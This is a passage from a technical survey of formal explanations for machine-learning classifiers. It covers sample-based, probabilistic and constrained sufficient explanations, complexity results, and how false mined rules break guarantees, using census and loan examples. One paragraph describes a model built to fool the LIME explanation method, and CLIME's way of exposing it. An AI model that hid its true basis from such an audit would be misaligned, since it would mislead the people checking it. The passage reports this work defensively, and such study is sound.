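| 1 | 0 | B |
| 0 | 0 | C |

The only minimal explanation for A is "feature 2 is on", and the only one for B is "feature 1 is on". The missing input (1, 1) matches both.

They prefer to give up minimality. An *irrefutable* explanation doesn't conflict with any set that suffices on the sample for another output. They tried it on a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features. The minimal explanation for classifying an antelope as a mammal is that it gives milk. The irrefutable one has 14 features, including that the antelope has four legs and a tail and is not venomous.

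Part of this length comes from impossible animals. The minimal explanation for classifying a crow as a bird is that it has feathers. This conflicts with the antelope's explanation because the feature space includes feathered animals that give milk. No such animals exist, so the conflict is harmless, and a constraint excluding them would remove it. Amgoud and colleagues suggest this use of constraints as future work.

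Their other solution is to train a decision tree that agrees with the classifier on every row and then explain the tree over the full feature space. The antelope's explanation is again that it gives milk, and the crow's becomes "no milk, feathers". These explanations are short and coherent, but they explain the tree rather than the classifier, and the two may disagree on an animal outside the sample.

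Irrefutable explanations can also be false. In one of the paper's examples, the sample contains (0, 0) with output 0 and (0, 1) with output 1. "Feature 2 is off" is an irrefutable explanation for (0, 0), but the classifier outputs 1 for (1, 0), which is not in the sample.

### Explanations that new data cannot overturn

Mencía and colleagues ask which sample-based explanations must be true over the whole feature space, whatever the classifier does on inputs outside the sample. An explanation meets this condition exactly when the sample contains all of its completions with the right output. If any completion is missing, some classifier that fits the sample gives that completion a different output.

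The test is a matter of counting. If the free features have d₁, d₂, … possible values, the sample must contain d₁ × d₂ × … matching rows, all with the original output. In the six-row dataset, this gives three kinds of explanation for row 5:

| Features fixed | Completions | In the sample | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 8 | 2 | false |
| {3, 4} | 4 | 2 | true, but the sample cannot prove it |
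| {1, 2, 4} | 2 | 2 | proved by rows 5 and 6 |

Each yes-or-no feature left free doubles the number of rows needed, so these explanations are long unless the sample is nearly complete. For the zoo animals, the shortest explanations averaged 14.98 features out of 16. On a chess dataset with 3,196 rows and 36 features, the average was 33.68. The best explanation there fixed 31 features, which requires 32 matching rows. On a dataset of cars that contains all 1,728 combinations of feature values, the average was 2.10 out of 6.

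Impossible inputs make the problem worse because a sample of real inputs never includes them. A single impossible completion makes the count fail, even if the sample contains every completion that can occur. With a sound constraint, the sample would need to contain only the completions that the constraint allows. The resulting explanation would be true of every real input, and finding it would not require access to the classifier's internals.

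### How far a random sample can be trusted

Most samples are far from complete, but a large random one still gives some assurance. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) treats the choice of an explanation as a learning problem, in which each subset of the input's features is a candidate rule for predicting the output. With n features there are 2ⁿ candidates. Suppose the rows are independent draws from the source that will produce future inputs, and we choose the input to explain in advance. By a standard bound from learning theory, we can then be 95% confident that, for every candidate without an exception in the sample, the share of future inputs that are exceptions is at most:

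> (n × ln 2 + ln 20) / m

For 16 features and 10,000 rows, this is 0.14% of all inputs, including those to which the explanation does not apply. If the explanation applies to only 1% of inputs, as many as 14% of those could be exceptions. Narrow explanations are therefore the least reliable, and a person with an unusual combination of values often gets a narrow one.

### At least a share δ of completions

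If a few exceptions are acceptable, we can put that into the definition. Let x be a random input from some probability distribution, and choose a required share δ, such as 0.95. A set S is a *probabilistic sufficient explanation* if:

> Pr(f(x) = f(v), given that x agrees with v on S) ≥ δ

An impossible input has probability zero, so it can't affect the result. For example, with Status and Sex fixed for the separated man in the census example, the decision list predicts under 50k unless his relationship is Husband. The table gives three sets of weights for the relationships of separated men, the last two invented for illustration.

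| Relationship | Prediction | Equal weights | Husband impossible | Husband rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not-in-family | under 50k | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Husband | at least 50k | 0.25 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Wife | under 50k | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| The fourth value | under 50k | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Share with the same prediction | | 75% | 100% | 98% |

At δ = 0.95, {Status, Sex} fails with equal weights and passes with either of the other weightings. The last column has no counterpart in the earlier sections, where a constraint had to either allow or forbid the separated husband. If a few legally separated couples share a home, the probability can reflect that. With δ = 1, the definition becomes the constrained one again, with a constraint that allows exactly the inputs whose probability is above zero.

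### What equal weights hide

*Uniform* weights are the simplest choice. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) defines δ as a fraction of all completions, so every combination counts equally, including impossible ones. As in the table, these can make an explanation fail even though it is true of every real person.

Impossible inputs can also make a poor explanation pass. Suppose all twelve month variables of a one-hot encoding are free, and the classifier changes its output only for the December setting. The output then stays the same for 4,095 of the 4,096 settings, or 99.98%, but for only 11 of the 12 real months, or about 92%. The explanation would fail the ordinary test because of December alone.

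Adding a feature can also make a probabilistic explanation worse, whereas deletion relies on this never happening. Yang (2026) reports this as a general result in *On the Computational Tractability of Probabilistic Global and Local Sufficient Explanation*. For example, suppose a classifier has two yes-or-no features, with all four inputs equally likely, and outputs 0 for (1, 0) and 1 for everything else. We want to explain the input (1, 1) with δ = 0.7. With nothing fixed, 75% of inputs have the same output as (1, 1), so the empty set passes. Fixing only feature 1 lowers the share to 50%. If deletion tries to remove feature 2 first, it therefore keeps that feature. It then removes feature 1 and returns {2}, even though feature 2 can now be removed too.

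### Learning the distribution

In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) learn the weights from data using a *probabilistic circuit*. This is a model of the data whose structure lets us compute many probabilities exactly, such as the probability of a partly specified input.

Even so, the share in the definition is hard to compute, so they use the classifier's average score instead. Suppose the classifier gives each input a score from 0 to 1 and outputs "yes" if the score is at least T. For an input classified "yes", they look for a set of at most k features that maximizes the average score of the completions. If several sets tie, they prefer the one whose feature values are most probable.

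A high average score guarantees a minimum share. Let p be the share of completions that keep the output "yes", and let U be an upper limit on their scores. These completions score at most U and the others score below T, so the average A is at most pU + (1 − p)T. Rearranging gives:

> p ≥ (A − T) / (U − T)

If T is 0.5, U is 1 and the average score is 0.9, at least 80% of the completions, weighted by probability, keep the output. An average of 0.6 guarantees only 20%, though the real share may be much higher.

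Wang and colleagues assume that the learned distribution is accurate. If it is not, the computed share is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. Suppose the distribution comes from older data in which 2% of separated men were recorded as husbands, but in a new region 10% are. The computed share for {Status, Sex} is then 98% and the true share is 90%, so the explanation wrongly passes at δ = 0.95. As with learned generators, a group missing from the training data may get almost no weight. Many density models also give a little weight even to impossible inputs, though this matters less here than in a proof.

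### Three ways to fill in the free features

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, sort existing definitions by the values that the free features take:

- *Baseline* sufficiency uses one fixed set of values, such as a masking token in place of each missing word.
- *Probabilistic* sufficiency draws the values from a distribution and allows a small share of failures.
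- *Robust* sufficiency requires the output to stay the same for all values in some region, usually a ball around the input.

A baseline test checks a single completion, which may be impossible. For the separated man with Status and Sex fixed, a baseline record with the relationship Husband produces a separated husband, and the explanation fails. If the baseline has Not-in-family instead, the explanation passes. Neither result is much evidence about other separated men.

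The paper's solution is to train the network to select its own explanation. The network outputs a prediction and a score for each feature, and the features with high scores form S. It then processes the input again with the other features replaced, and training penalises it for changing its prediction or selecting too many features. Inputs with replaced features are therefore no longer unfamiliar to the network. This resembles the retraining by Hase and colleagues, except that the network learns which features to keep instead of having random ones removed. Training tests only some replacements, so it does not prove that S preserves the prediction under all of them.

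### Sampling under logical rules

Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues combine constraints with sampling in *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*. Their method, CLIME, is a version of LIME that draws its artificial inputs only from those that satisfy a logical formula. Its samplers give every allowed input an equal, or very nearly equal, chance of being drawn.

They tested it on bank records, with random forests that predict whether a client will open a term deposit. One rule, which comes from the encoding, is that if a client has never been contacted, the time since the last contact must be undefined and its outcome unknown. Other rules are less certain, such as that students are unmarried and under 35, and that people with administrative jobs have a secondary education.

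The researchers measured *fidelity*, the share of allowed inputs for which LIME's simple formula predicts the same class as the forest. Adding the rules alone hardly changed fidelity, from 0.90 to 0.89. When they also restricted the inputs to clients never contacted before, it rose to 0.98. The three features about earlier contacts, which are the same for all these clients, then disappeared from the explanations, although they had been among the five most common without constraints.

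CLIME can also expose a model built to deceive LIME. On a dataset about reoffending, the researchers allowed only inputs within a few changes of real records, where artificial inputs are harder for the model to detect. With at most two changes, race was the top feature in 60% of CLIME's explanations, while LIME never ranked it first in 200 attempts.

The same kind of sampler could estimate the share for a sufficient explanation if the fixed features were added to the formula. But unless the user supplies weights, which the samplers also support, every allowed input would count equally regardless of its real frequency. A combination that one client in a million has would count as much as the most common one.

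### What a new applicant can rely on

Suppose an explanation says that certain features guarantee a loan, and a new applicant matches it. Whether she can expect the same decision depends on which completions the test covered:

| Explanation | When will she get the same decision? |
|---|---|
| Constrained, with a sound constraint | Always |
| Sample-based | Certainly only if her record is in the sample |
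| Sample-based, with every completion recorded | Always |
| Probabilistic, with an accurate distribution | With probability at least δ, if she is a random matching applicant |
| Probabilistic, with equal weights | Unknown, since the share among real applicants may be lower |
| Baseline | Certainly only if her other features have the baseline values |
| Robust, proved for a ball | Whenever her other features lie within the ball |

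The probability in the fourth row is an average over everyone who matches, and the exceptions may all belong to one group. Suppose the model approves every man and refuses every woman, and 97% of single applicants who want a car loan are men. Then {single, car} passes as an explanation for approval at δ = 0.95, even if the distribution is exactly right. A single woman who wants a car loan also matches this explanation, but the model will always refuse her.

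## How constraints change the difficulty of the computation

A program can check an explanation against a sample in seconds, but a proof has to cover every allowed completion, and no known method always does this quickly. Whether a constraint makes the proof harder depends on the form in which the classifier and the constraint are given. This is why Gorji and Rubin can prove that a constraint adds no difficulty, while Amir and colleagues prove that it can turn an easy problem into one that is probably intractable.

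### Classes of problem

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the solving time grows with the size of the input, which here means the size of the classifier and the constraint. *P* contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. *NP* contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. One example is "Can changing at most three features flip the output?", where the changed input proves the "yes". *co-NP* contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof, such as "Does S guarantee the output?", where a single counterexample proves the "no".

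*#P* contains counting problems, such as how many completions of S flip the output. The *second level of the polynomial hierarchy* contains questions that involve one search inside another, such as "Is there a set of at most three features that guarantees the output?" Proposing a set is not enough to prove that the answer is yes, because checking the set against all its completions is itself a co-NP question.

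A problem is *hard* for a class if a polynomial method for it would give one for every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no polynomial method exists for a problem that is complete for any of the other classes.

### When a constraint adds no difficulty

Gorji and Rubin's result follows from their reduction to the formula κ → φ, where κ is the constraint and φ the classifier. If a program can build this formula in polynomial time, explaining φ with the constraint is no harder than the ordinary problem, apart from a polynomial factor. It is also no easier, because the ordinary problem is the special case where the constraint allows every input.

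For plain logical formulas, building κ → φ only requires writing an arrow between κ and φ. But checking an explanation of an arbitrary formula is co-NP-complete even without the constraint, so the problem is hard either way. The result is more useful for *decision diagrams*, which are like decision trees except that branches can merge again. In an *ordered* diagram, every path tests the features in the same order. Two diagrams with the same order can be combined into one whose size is at most roughly the product of theirs, and a program can check an explanation on the combined diagram in polynomial time.

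This no longer works if the two diagrams order their variables differently. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, Darwiche and Marquis (2011) compare which operations take polynomial time on more than a dozen representations of formulas. For two diagrams with different orders, even deciding whether any input satisfies both is NP-complete.

A decision tree and a neural detector differ even more. Rewriting the network as a tree can make it exponentially larger. Rewriting the tree as a network is easy, and Gorji and Rubin's theorem then applies, but the ordinary problem is now to explain a neural network rather than a tree.

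### A simple classifier with a neural detector

Amir and colleagues study two simple kinds of classifier with yes-or-no features. A *free* decision diagram, of which a decision tree is a special case, never tests the same feature twice on one path, but different paths can test features in different orders. A *linear classifier* adds up the weights of the features that are on and compares the total with a threshold. The table gives the difficulty of three tasks for each classifier, alone and with a neural network as the detector.

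| Task | Free diagram | With detector | Linear classifier | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the output | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient explanation | NP-complete | second-level complete | P | second-level complete |
| Number of completions that flip the output | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

With a decision tree alone, we can take each leaf with the other output and count the test results on its path that would have to change for the input to reach it. The leaf with the lowest count gives the smallest change. With a detector, this method can fail because the detector may reject every input that reaches that leaf, and checking this requires searching the inputs of a neural network.

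The deletion procedure has the same problem, because it repeatedly checks whether a set of feature values S is sufficient. For a decision tree without constraints, S is sufficient if every path to a leaf with the other output contradicts S, so each check takes one pass over the leaves. When a neural network detects impossible inputs, S can be sufficient even if it doesn't contradict one of these paths, because every input that matches S and follows the path may be impossible. Each check is then co-NP-complete.

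These results rest on a general theorem, that explaining a model under a detector is at least as hard as explaining the detector by itself. The proof starts with the ordinary problem of explaining why a network h gives its output for an input v, and turns it into a constrained problem:

1. The new classifier outputs 1 for v and 0 for every other input.
2. The new detector accepts exactly the inputs to which h gives a different output from v.

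A counterexample must have a different output from v and be accepted by the detector. The new classifier gives every other input a different output from v, so the counterexamples are the inputs other than v that the detector accepts. These are exactly the inputs that h classifies differently from v. A fast method for the constrained problem would therefore also explain any network h without a constraint, which is known to be hard.

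The proof requires classifiers that can single out one input and detectors whose outputs can be reversed. The theorem as stated swaps these conditions, but diagrams, linear classifiers and neural networks meet both. The proof also needs a small repair because the new detector rejects v, and a constraint should allow the input we are explaining. We can make the detector accept v as well, which is easy for a neural network. This adds no counterexample because v keeps its own output.

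If the classifier is a neural network, adding a detector that runs in polynomial time leaves each task in the same complexity class. In this sense, constraints increase the computational difficulty most for the models that people choose because they are easy to explain.

### Absorbing a detector of the same kind

Sometimes the classifier and the detector are the same type of model. Amir and colleagues call that type *self-aligned* if a polynomial-time algorithm can merge any such pair into one model of the same type whose ordinary explanations are the constrained explanations of the original classifier. The merged model uses Gorji and Rubin's formula, with the detector as the constraint.

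Neural networks are self-aligned because we can run the classifier and the detector side by side and add a few neurons to combine their outputs. For decision trees, we attach a copy of the detector's tree to each leaf of the classifier's tree and remove any test whose result is already known from the path. If the classifier has 100 leaves and the detector has 1,000, the combined tree has at most 100,000.

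Amir and colleagues claim the same for free diagrams, but that part of their proof fails. In a tree, only one path leads to each leaf, so it is clear which tests to cut. In a diagram, many paths with different test results can lead to the same leaf. For example, a diagram that computes whether an odd number of 20 features are on needs only 39 test nodes, but 524,288 paths lead to the answer "odd". Their procedure could need a separately trimmed copy of the detector for each path.

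A better procedure would not solve this in general. Darwiche and Marquis report that deciding whether two free diagrams accept a common input is NP-complete. We could decide this by taking an input that the first diagram rejects and finding the smallest change that makes the diagram accept it, with the second diagram as the detector. If one free diagram could always absorb another in polynomial time, we would only need to find the smallest change for a single diagram, which is in P. Free diagrams are therefore not self-aligned unless P = NP.

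Linear classifiers are not self-aligned either, under the same assumption. Suppose four features, all initially off, have the weights 4, 7, 9 and 12, and the classifier outputs 1 if the weights of the features that are on total at least 20. Without a constraint, we find the smallest change by turning on the heaviest features first, and 12 + 9 = 21 is enough. If a linear detector accepts only totals up to 20, the total must be exactly 20, and the only way to reach it is 4 + 7 + 9.

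Finding numbers that add up to an exact total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Amir and colleagues use it to prove that finding the smallest change is NP-complete for a linear classifier with a linear detector. If one linear classifier could always replace the classifier and detector, finding the smallest change would be in P.

### Which rules keep a decision tree easy to explain

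*Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* proves that even a tree with a single test is hard to explain when the constraints are rules that can take any form. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if a page is blank and 0 otherwise, and the constraint is that a page is either blank or contains a correct solution to a particular Sudoku. If the puzzle has no solution, every allowed page is blank, so the empty set explains the output for a blank page. If it has a solution, the explanation needs at least one feature. Finding an explanation therefore reveals whether the puzzle has a solution, and a contrastive explanation amounts to a solved puzzle. Deciding whether a Sudoku has a solution is NP-complete for grids of unlimited size.

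The problem becomes easy again if the rules are *tractable*, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether any given "or" statement follows from them. To check S, a program tests, for each leaf with the other output, whether the rules forbid S together with the path to that leaf.

Two kinds of tractable rule are especially common. *Krom* rules are "or" statements with two parts, such as "not a husband, or married". *Horn* rules have no "not" in their "if" conditions and have at most one conclusion, such as "if a shape is a rectangle and a diamond, then it is a square". In the table, "easy" means a polynomial-time method exists, "hard" means NP-hard, and "too many" means there can be exponentially many explanations.

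| Task for a decision tree | No rules | Any rules | Tractable or Horn rules | Krom rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one sufficient explanation | easy | hard | easy | easy |
| Find one with the fewest features | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| Find all sufficient explanations | too many | too many | too many | too many |
| Find one contrastive explanation | easy | hard | easy | easy |
| Find one with the fewest features | easy | hard | hard | easy |
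| Find all contrastive explanations | easy | too many | too many | easy |

Horn rules make it hard to find the fewest changes that alter a classifier's output. Suppose the law requires people to register if they hold certain pairs of licences, and a decision tree tests only whether someone is registered. A person who holds every licence gets the other output only by cancelling the registration and giving up at least one licence from each pair. One contrastive explanation is easy to find by giving up all the licences, then taking each one back unless it completes a pair. Finding the fewest licences to give up is the vertex-cover problem, whose yes-or-no version is NP-complete. If one licence forms a pair with each of ten others, giving up that one is enough, but a person using the step-by-step method may keep it and give up the other ten.

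Many rules from the encoding are Krom rules. "If income is at least $40,000, it is at least $30,000" has two parts when written with "or", and "at most one colour" breaks down into one such rule for each pair of colours. But "at least one colour" has a part for every colour. Adding this rule keeps the rules tractable but can greatly increase the number of contrastive explanations.

For example, suppose a tree outputs 0 only if none of 20 traffic lights is red, and in the input all 20 are red. If every light must be red, yellow or green, each can change in two ways, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 contrastive explanations. If a light can also be none of the three, it is enough to switch off red in every light, so there is only one contrastive explanation. This "at most one" rule, which was safer for shirt colours, is also easier to compute with here.

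Mined rules may not be Krom or Horn, since they can have many conditions and contain "not". *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* suggests first translating a difficult set of rules into a tractable form. The translation can take a long time, but a program can do it once and reuse the result for every applicant. In the worst case, the translated rules are exponentially larger than the originals.

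### The cost of wider coverage

Coverage-based explanations are harder to compute than ordinary constrained ones. For an arbitrary classifier, checking whether a set of features is sufficient stays in co-NP when a constraint is added, as long as a program can quickly test whether an input obeys the constraint. Cooper and Amgoud prove that testing whether a sufficient set is coverage-based is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The test has to consider every other set of features with wider coverage, and to rule one out it must find an allowed input that matches that set but has a different output.

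To find a coverage-based explanation, Cooper and Amgoud start with all the features and call an *oracle*, an imaginary subroutine that searches in one step for a sufficient set with strictly wider coverage than the current set. If the oracle finds such a set, that set replaces the current one, and the process repeats. With n features, the process takes at most n calls, because each replacement implies fewer of the original feature values than the set before it.

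The earlier example classifier outputs 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. To explain its output for a pregnant woman, the search starts with {woman, pregnant}. It then moves to {woman}, which is also sufficient and covers more people. The search stops there because {woman} implies only one of her two feature values. In general, removing any redundant features from the final set takes up to 2n further calls to an ordinary solver. Without constraints, the method reduces to ordinary deletion, so the constraints cause all the extra difficulty.

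Coverage-based explanations also take longer to compute from a sample than ordinary ones, though the time stays polynomial. With m rows and n features, finding one takes on the order of m² × n² steps. For 10,000 rows and 20 features, that is 40 billion steps, compared with four million for an ordinary sample-based explanation.

### What the worst case leaves open

Unless P = NP, no method is fast for every classifier and constraint, but the hardness results don't show how often difficult cases arise. The classifier in Amir and colleagues' proof accepts a single input, which nobody would train a model to do, and Amir and colleagues acknowledge that particular models may be easier to explain than the worst case suggests. A modern solver completes an ordinary 9 × 9 Sudoku in a fraction of a second, and Yu and colleagues explained small neural networks in about 0.2 seconds or less on average,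 with or without rules.

Two problems in the same complexity class can also take very different amounts of time. Suppose a neural classifier has 20 relus that a verifier cannot settle in advance. Each can be on or off, so there are up to 2²⁰ cases, or about a million. Adding a detector with another 20 such relus raises the limit to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, although the problem remains in co-NP. But a constraint may also let the verifier discard most cases early. Only experiments can show which effect is larger for a given pair of models.

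Recent progress on the theory is unlikely to make explanations faster to compute. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, requires exponential time. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted it with a faster algorithm. Aaronson (2026) gives the algorithm's running time for n variables as roughly exp(n/√log n), so NP-hardness is no longer a reason to expect fully exponential time. The results above still hold, since they assume at most that P and NP differ. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory.

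## How a false constraint breaks the guarantee

A solver can prove an explanation as easily under a false constraint as under a true one. The proof is valid either way, but a false constraint excludes inputs that can occur. In the census example, every man who is not in a family is separated under rule r1. Adding this rule shortened the separated man's explanation from {Status, Relationship, Sex} to {Relationship, Sex}.

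### r1 in the full census data

The separated man is the only man in the six sample records who is not in a family, so the only evidence for r1 is the input that r1 helps to explain.

The full data contradict the constraint. In *uci adult income*, a copy of the Adult data on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the first record is a 39-year-old man who is not in a family and has never married, and the third is a man who is not in a family and is divorced. The table gives the marital status of everyone listed as "not in a family" or "husband" in the 30,162 training records with no missing values.

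| Marital status | Not in a family | Husband |
|---|---|---|
| Never married | 4,448 | 0 |
| Divorced | 2,268 | 0 |
| Widowed | 432 | 0 |
| Separated | 383 | 0 |
| Married, spouse absent | 181 | 0 |
| Married to a civilian | 14 | 12,454 |
| Married to a member of the armed forces | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 7,726 | 12,463 |

The first column includes women, to whom r1 does not apply, but only 5% of the people in it are separated. Even if "separated" also covered divorced people and those with an absent spouse, 63% of them would have another marital status.

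Rule r2, that every husband is married, has no exception among 12,463 husbands. But it shortens the separated man's explanation to {Status, Sex}, as large a reduction as r1 gives, so a reader cannot tell from the length which rule is false.

The explanation from r1 is false for a married man who is not in a family, because the decision list predicts at least 50k for him. The data contain 14 married people who are not in a family, or 195 if the list also counts people with an absent spouse as married. Very likely, at least one of them is a man.

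Yu and colleagues use r1 only as an illustration, and their mining method would not return it from the full data. But they call the contrastive explanation {Status} "clearly erroneous" because r1 forbids the married man that the explanation relies on. If such men exist, the explanation is correct and the error is in r1.

Although r1 is wrong about most of the men it describes, {Relationship, Sex} is wrong about very few of them. The list also predicts under 50k for men outside a family who are divorced, widowed or never married, so excluding them from the proof does no harm. Conversely, a rule with few exceptions can do harm if the model gives those exceptions a different output. In the earlier example of a model that approves only men, 97% of single applicants for car loans were men. A rule that all these applicants are men has few exceptions, but the model rejects every woman it leaves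 out.

### Two thousand rules at once

The rules that Yu and colleagues mined were much more accurate than r1, holding for 99.08% of test records on average. But a solver excludes any input that breaks even one rule, so the important figure is the number of inputs that obey all of them.

The average number of rules an input breaks is the sum of the rules' violation rates. The datasets have 2,116 rules on average, and a rule fails for 0.92% of inputs on average, which gives about 19 broken rules per input. This figure is rough because it multiplies two averages over datasets, and the datasets with the most rules may have unusually accurate or inaccurate ones.

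The share of inputs that the solver excludes depends on how the violations overlap:

| How the violations fall | Inputs that break at least one rule | Rules broken by each of those inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The same inputs break every rule | 0.92% | 2,116 |
| A tenth of the inputs account for all violations | 10% | about 195 |
| Every input breaks the same number of rules | 100% | about 19 |

The share of inputs that break at least one rule cannot be lower than in the first row, because it is at least the violation rate of the rule broken most often, which is at least the average. If the rules failed independently, only about three inputs in a billion would obey them all. Mined rules are far from independent, since one unusual person can break many related rules, so the true share is probably well below 100%. Yu and colleagues do not report it, although it would take only one more count on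 the same test records.

### What a lack of exceptions proves

Suppose inputs break a rule at an unknown rate p. The chance that n independent records contain no exception is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). At p = 3/n this is about 5%. If a rule has no exception in n records, we can therefore be 95% confident that its violation rate is at most about:

> 3 / n

For 1,000 records, that is 0.3% of all inputs. A rule that rarely applies could still fail often when it does, so it is more informative to let n be the number of records to which the rule applies. For small n, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

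| Rule | Records it applies to | Largest violation rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| r1, in the six sample records | 1 | 95% |
| Everyone in the armed forces is a man | 9 | 28% |
| r2 | 12,463 | 0.024% |

The middle rule holds in all 30,162 complete records because the nine armed forces members among them are all men. It is false because women also serve. If one in eight members of the armed forces were a woman, nine randomly chosen members would all be men about 30% of the time. A miner that does not require a minimum number of supporting records would return this rule with a perfect score.

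When we test many rules, some false ones will have no exceptions by luck. For m rules, the chance that at least one with a violation rate above p has no exception is at most m × e^(−pn). Setting this to 5% gives a bound that holds for all the rules at once:

> ln(m / 0.05) / n

With 1,000 records, testing 2,000 rules instead of one raises the bound only from 0.3% to 1.06% per rule.

However, if the same records were used to find the rules, m has to include every rule the miner considered, not just the ones it kept. The Arrowhead dataset had more than 50 million possible rules with three conditions and about 100 training records. If every rule failed for 12% of inputs, about 140 would still have no exception in the data. With m = 140, the formula gives a bound of 7.9%, which is wrong for all 140 rules. With m = 50 million, it gives 20.7%, which is correct but too weak to be very useful.

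A bound on each rule also doesn't give a useful bound on the whole constraint, because adding up 1.06% for each of 2,000 rules gives more than 2,000%. It is better to treat the constraint as a single rule and test it on records that weren't used in mining. If 1,000 such records all obey every rule, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of future inputs will break any of them. If 50 of the 1,000 break at least one rule, the constraint excludes about 5% of real inputs, give or take 1.4 percentage points.

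### When the explained input breaks a rule

If the explained input violates the constraint, a set of its features can pass the test because no allowed input has those feature values, as happened with generators.

The first man in the Adult data has never married and is not in a family. If r1 is the constraint and the classifier uses only working hours, fixing his status, relationship and sex leaves no allowed completion, because r1 forbids every never-married man outside a family. The solver then finds no counterexample, so {Status, Relationship, Sex} passes even though the classifier uses none of these features. The same set would also pass if the classifier gave him the opposite output.

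The set is minimal, so checking that no feature can be removed does not reveal the problem. If we free any one of the three features, allowed completions reappear, and some of them have working hours that change the output. The deletion procedure will return this set if it tests working hours for removal before the other three features.

The features mentioned in a broken rule are always enough to pass the test, so the smallest explanation never has more features than the rule mentions. Contrastive explanations tend to get longer, because the changed input must satisfy every rule and so must differ from the original in at least one feature of each broken rule.

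Yu and colleagues found shorter sufficient explanations and longer contrastive ones, as their theorems predict under the assumption that the explained input obeys the rules. But in their experiments they explained all the test records, and they do not mention setting aside those that broke a rule. Some of the largest changes, such as the explanation that shrank from 17 features to 2, could therefore come from inputs that broke a rule. Audemard and colleagues avoided the problem by discarding such inputs.

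The remedy is to check the input against every rule before calling the solver, which takes almost no time. If the input breaks a rule, that rule is false, and the user has to remove it before seeking an explanation.

### Constraints that leave almost nothing

An explained input can satisfy every constraint and still have hardly any allowed completions. In one case, mining constraints leads to this result.

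Suppose all the features are yes-or-no, and a miner returns every rule, however long, that has no exception in the data. No record has all the values of an input outside the data, so there is a smallest combination of that input's values that no record has. This gives the rule that an input with all but one of these values does not have the last one. At least one record supports the rule and none contradicts it, so the miner returns it, and it forbids the input. Since this is true of any input outside the data, the constraint allows only the training records.

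When a constraint allows only the inputs in the data, the explanations are the same as the sample-based ones described earlier and have the same weaknesses, even though a solver has proved them. With 20 binary features and 1,000 different records, the proof would cover 1,000 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. Limiting the length of rules saves time and also keeps the constraint from excluding every input that isn't in the data.

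One warning sign is that an explanation has few allowed completions. A solver can list them up to some limit, or a sampler can draw some for a person to inspect. If an explanation fixes 3 of 20 features and its only allowed completions are a few training records, it does little more than summarize those records.

### Typing errors, filters and chosen inputs

The statistical bounds assume that the records are correct and come from the same source as future inputs. *Approximate Denial Constraints* (2020) discusses the first assumption. A denial constraint is a rule that certain conditions never hold together. The paper's example is that, within a state, people with higher incomes pay more tax. One mistyped tax payment is enough to break this rule, so a miner that allows no exceptions will miss it. The paper therefore looks for rules that hold for most of the data, and notes that "most" can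 be measured in several ways, none clearly the best.

Tolerating exceptions to a constraint is risky for an explanation because some of the exceptions may be real. Of the 14 people recorded as married to a civilian but not in a family, some may be recorded wrongly and others may live apart from their spouses. They make up 0.18% of the people outside a family, so the 0.5% limit on exceptions that Zhao and colleagues use would allow the rule "nobody outside a family is married to a civilian". If the list's "married" means married to a civilian or a member of the armed forces, this rule brings back the explanation {Relationship, Sex}, because no one in the data who is outside a family has a spouse in the armed forces. The explanation would then be false for any man among the 14.

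It would be false for such a man even if his record contained a typing error. The classifier's only input is the record, and it predicts at least 50k for anyone whose record says "married". Future records will contain errors too, so a constraint that excludes them holds for the people the records describe but not for every input the classifier will receive.

The second assumption fails when the population changes or when the data come from only part of it. According to UCI's *Adult*, the records come from the 1994 census database and include only people who were over 16 and worked more than zero hours a week. The rule "everyone works at least one hour a week" therefore has no exceptions in the file, and testing it on held-out records would not reveal any, because those records went through the same filter. But a company that uses the classifier on retired people will regularly encounter inputs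 that violate the rule.

The bounds don't protect against someone who chooses inputs deliberately. If 0.3% of ordinary inputs break a constraint, an attacker can submit only inputs from that 0.3%. An ordinary sufficient explanation holds for those inputs too, which is a good reason to prefer it when someone could gain from an unexpected output.

The person who writes the constraint can also abuse it. Any set of features S is sufficient under a constraint that forbids all counterexamples to S. A lender that wants to hide its use of gender can look for a plausible constraint that excludes the female applicants who would reveal it, so that the explanation includes only a proxy for gender. The solver will then certify that explanation. An auditor therefore needs to see the constraints, and preferably to choose them.

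### Finding the rules behind an explanation

Nobody can review 2,000 rules for each decision, but an explanation usually depends on only some of them. The full version of the paper by Yu and colleagues includes an algorithm for finding these:

1. Check whether the explanation holds without any rules. If it does, report that it used none.
2. Otherwise, start with all the rules and try removing one.
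3. If the explanation still holds, discard that rule. If it fails, keep the rule.
4. Repeat with each of the other rules, and report the ones that remain.

For the explanation {Relationship, Sex}, with r1 and r2 as the constraint, the algorithm discards r2 and reports r1. Anyone who knows an unmarried man who lives alone can then see that the explanation relies on a false rule. With 2,000 rules, the algorithm needs about 2,001 checks, while finding the explanation takes one check per feature.

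The reported set is minimal, but there may be others. Consider another rule with no exception in the six sample records, r3, that every separated person is not in a family. In the full data it is false for 556 of the 939 separated people. Both r2 and r3 forbid the separated husband, so either is enough to support {Status, Sex}. The algorithm reports whichever it tries to remove last:

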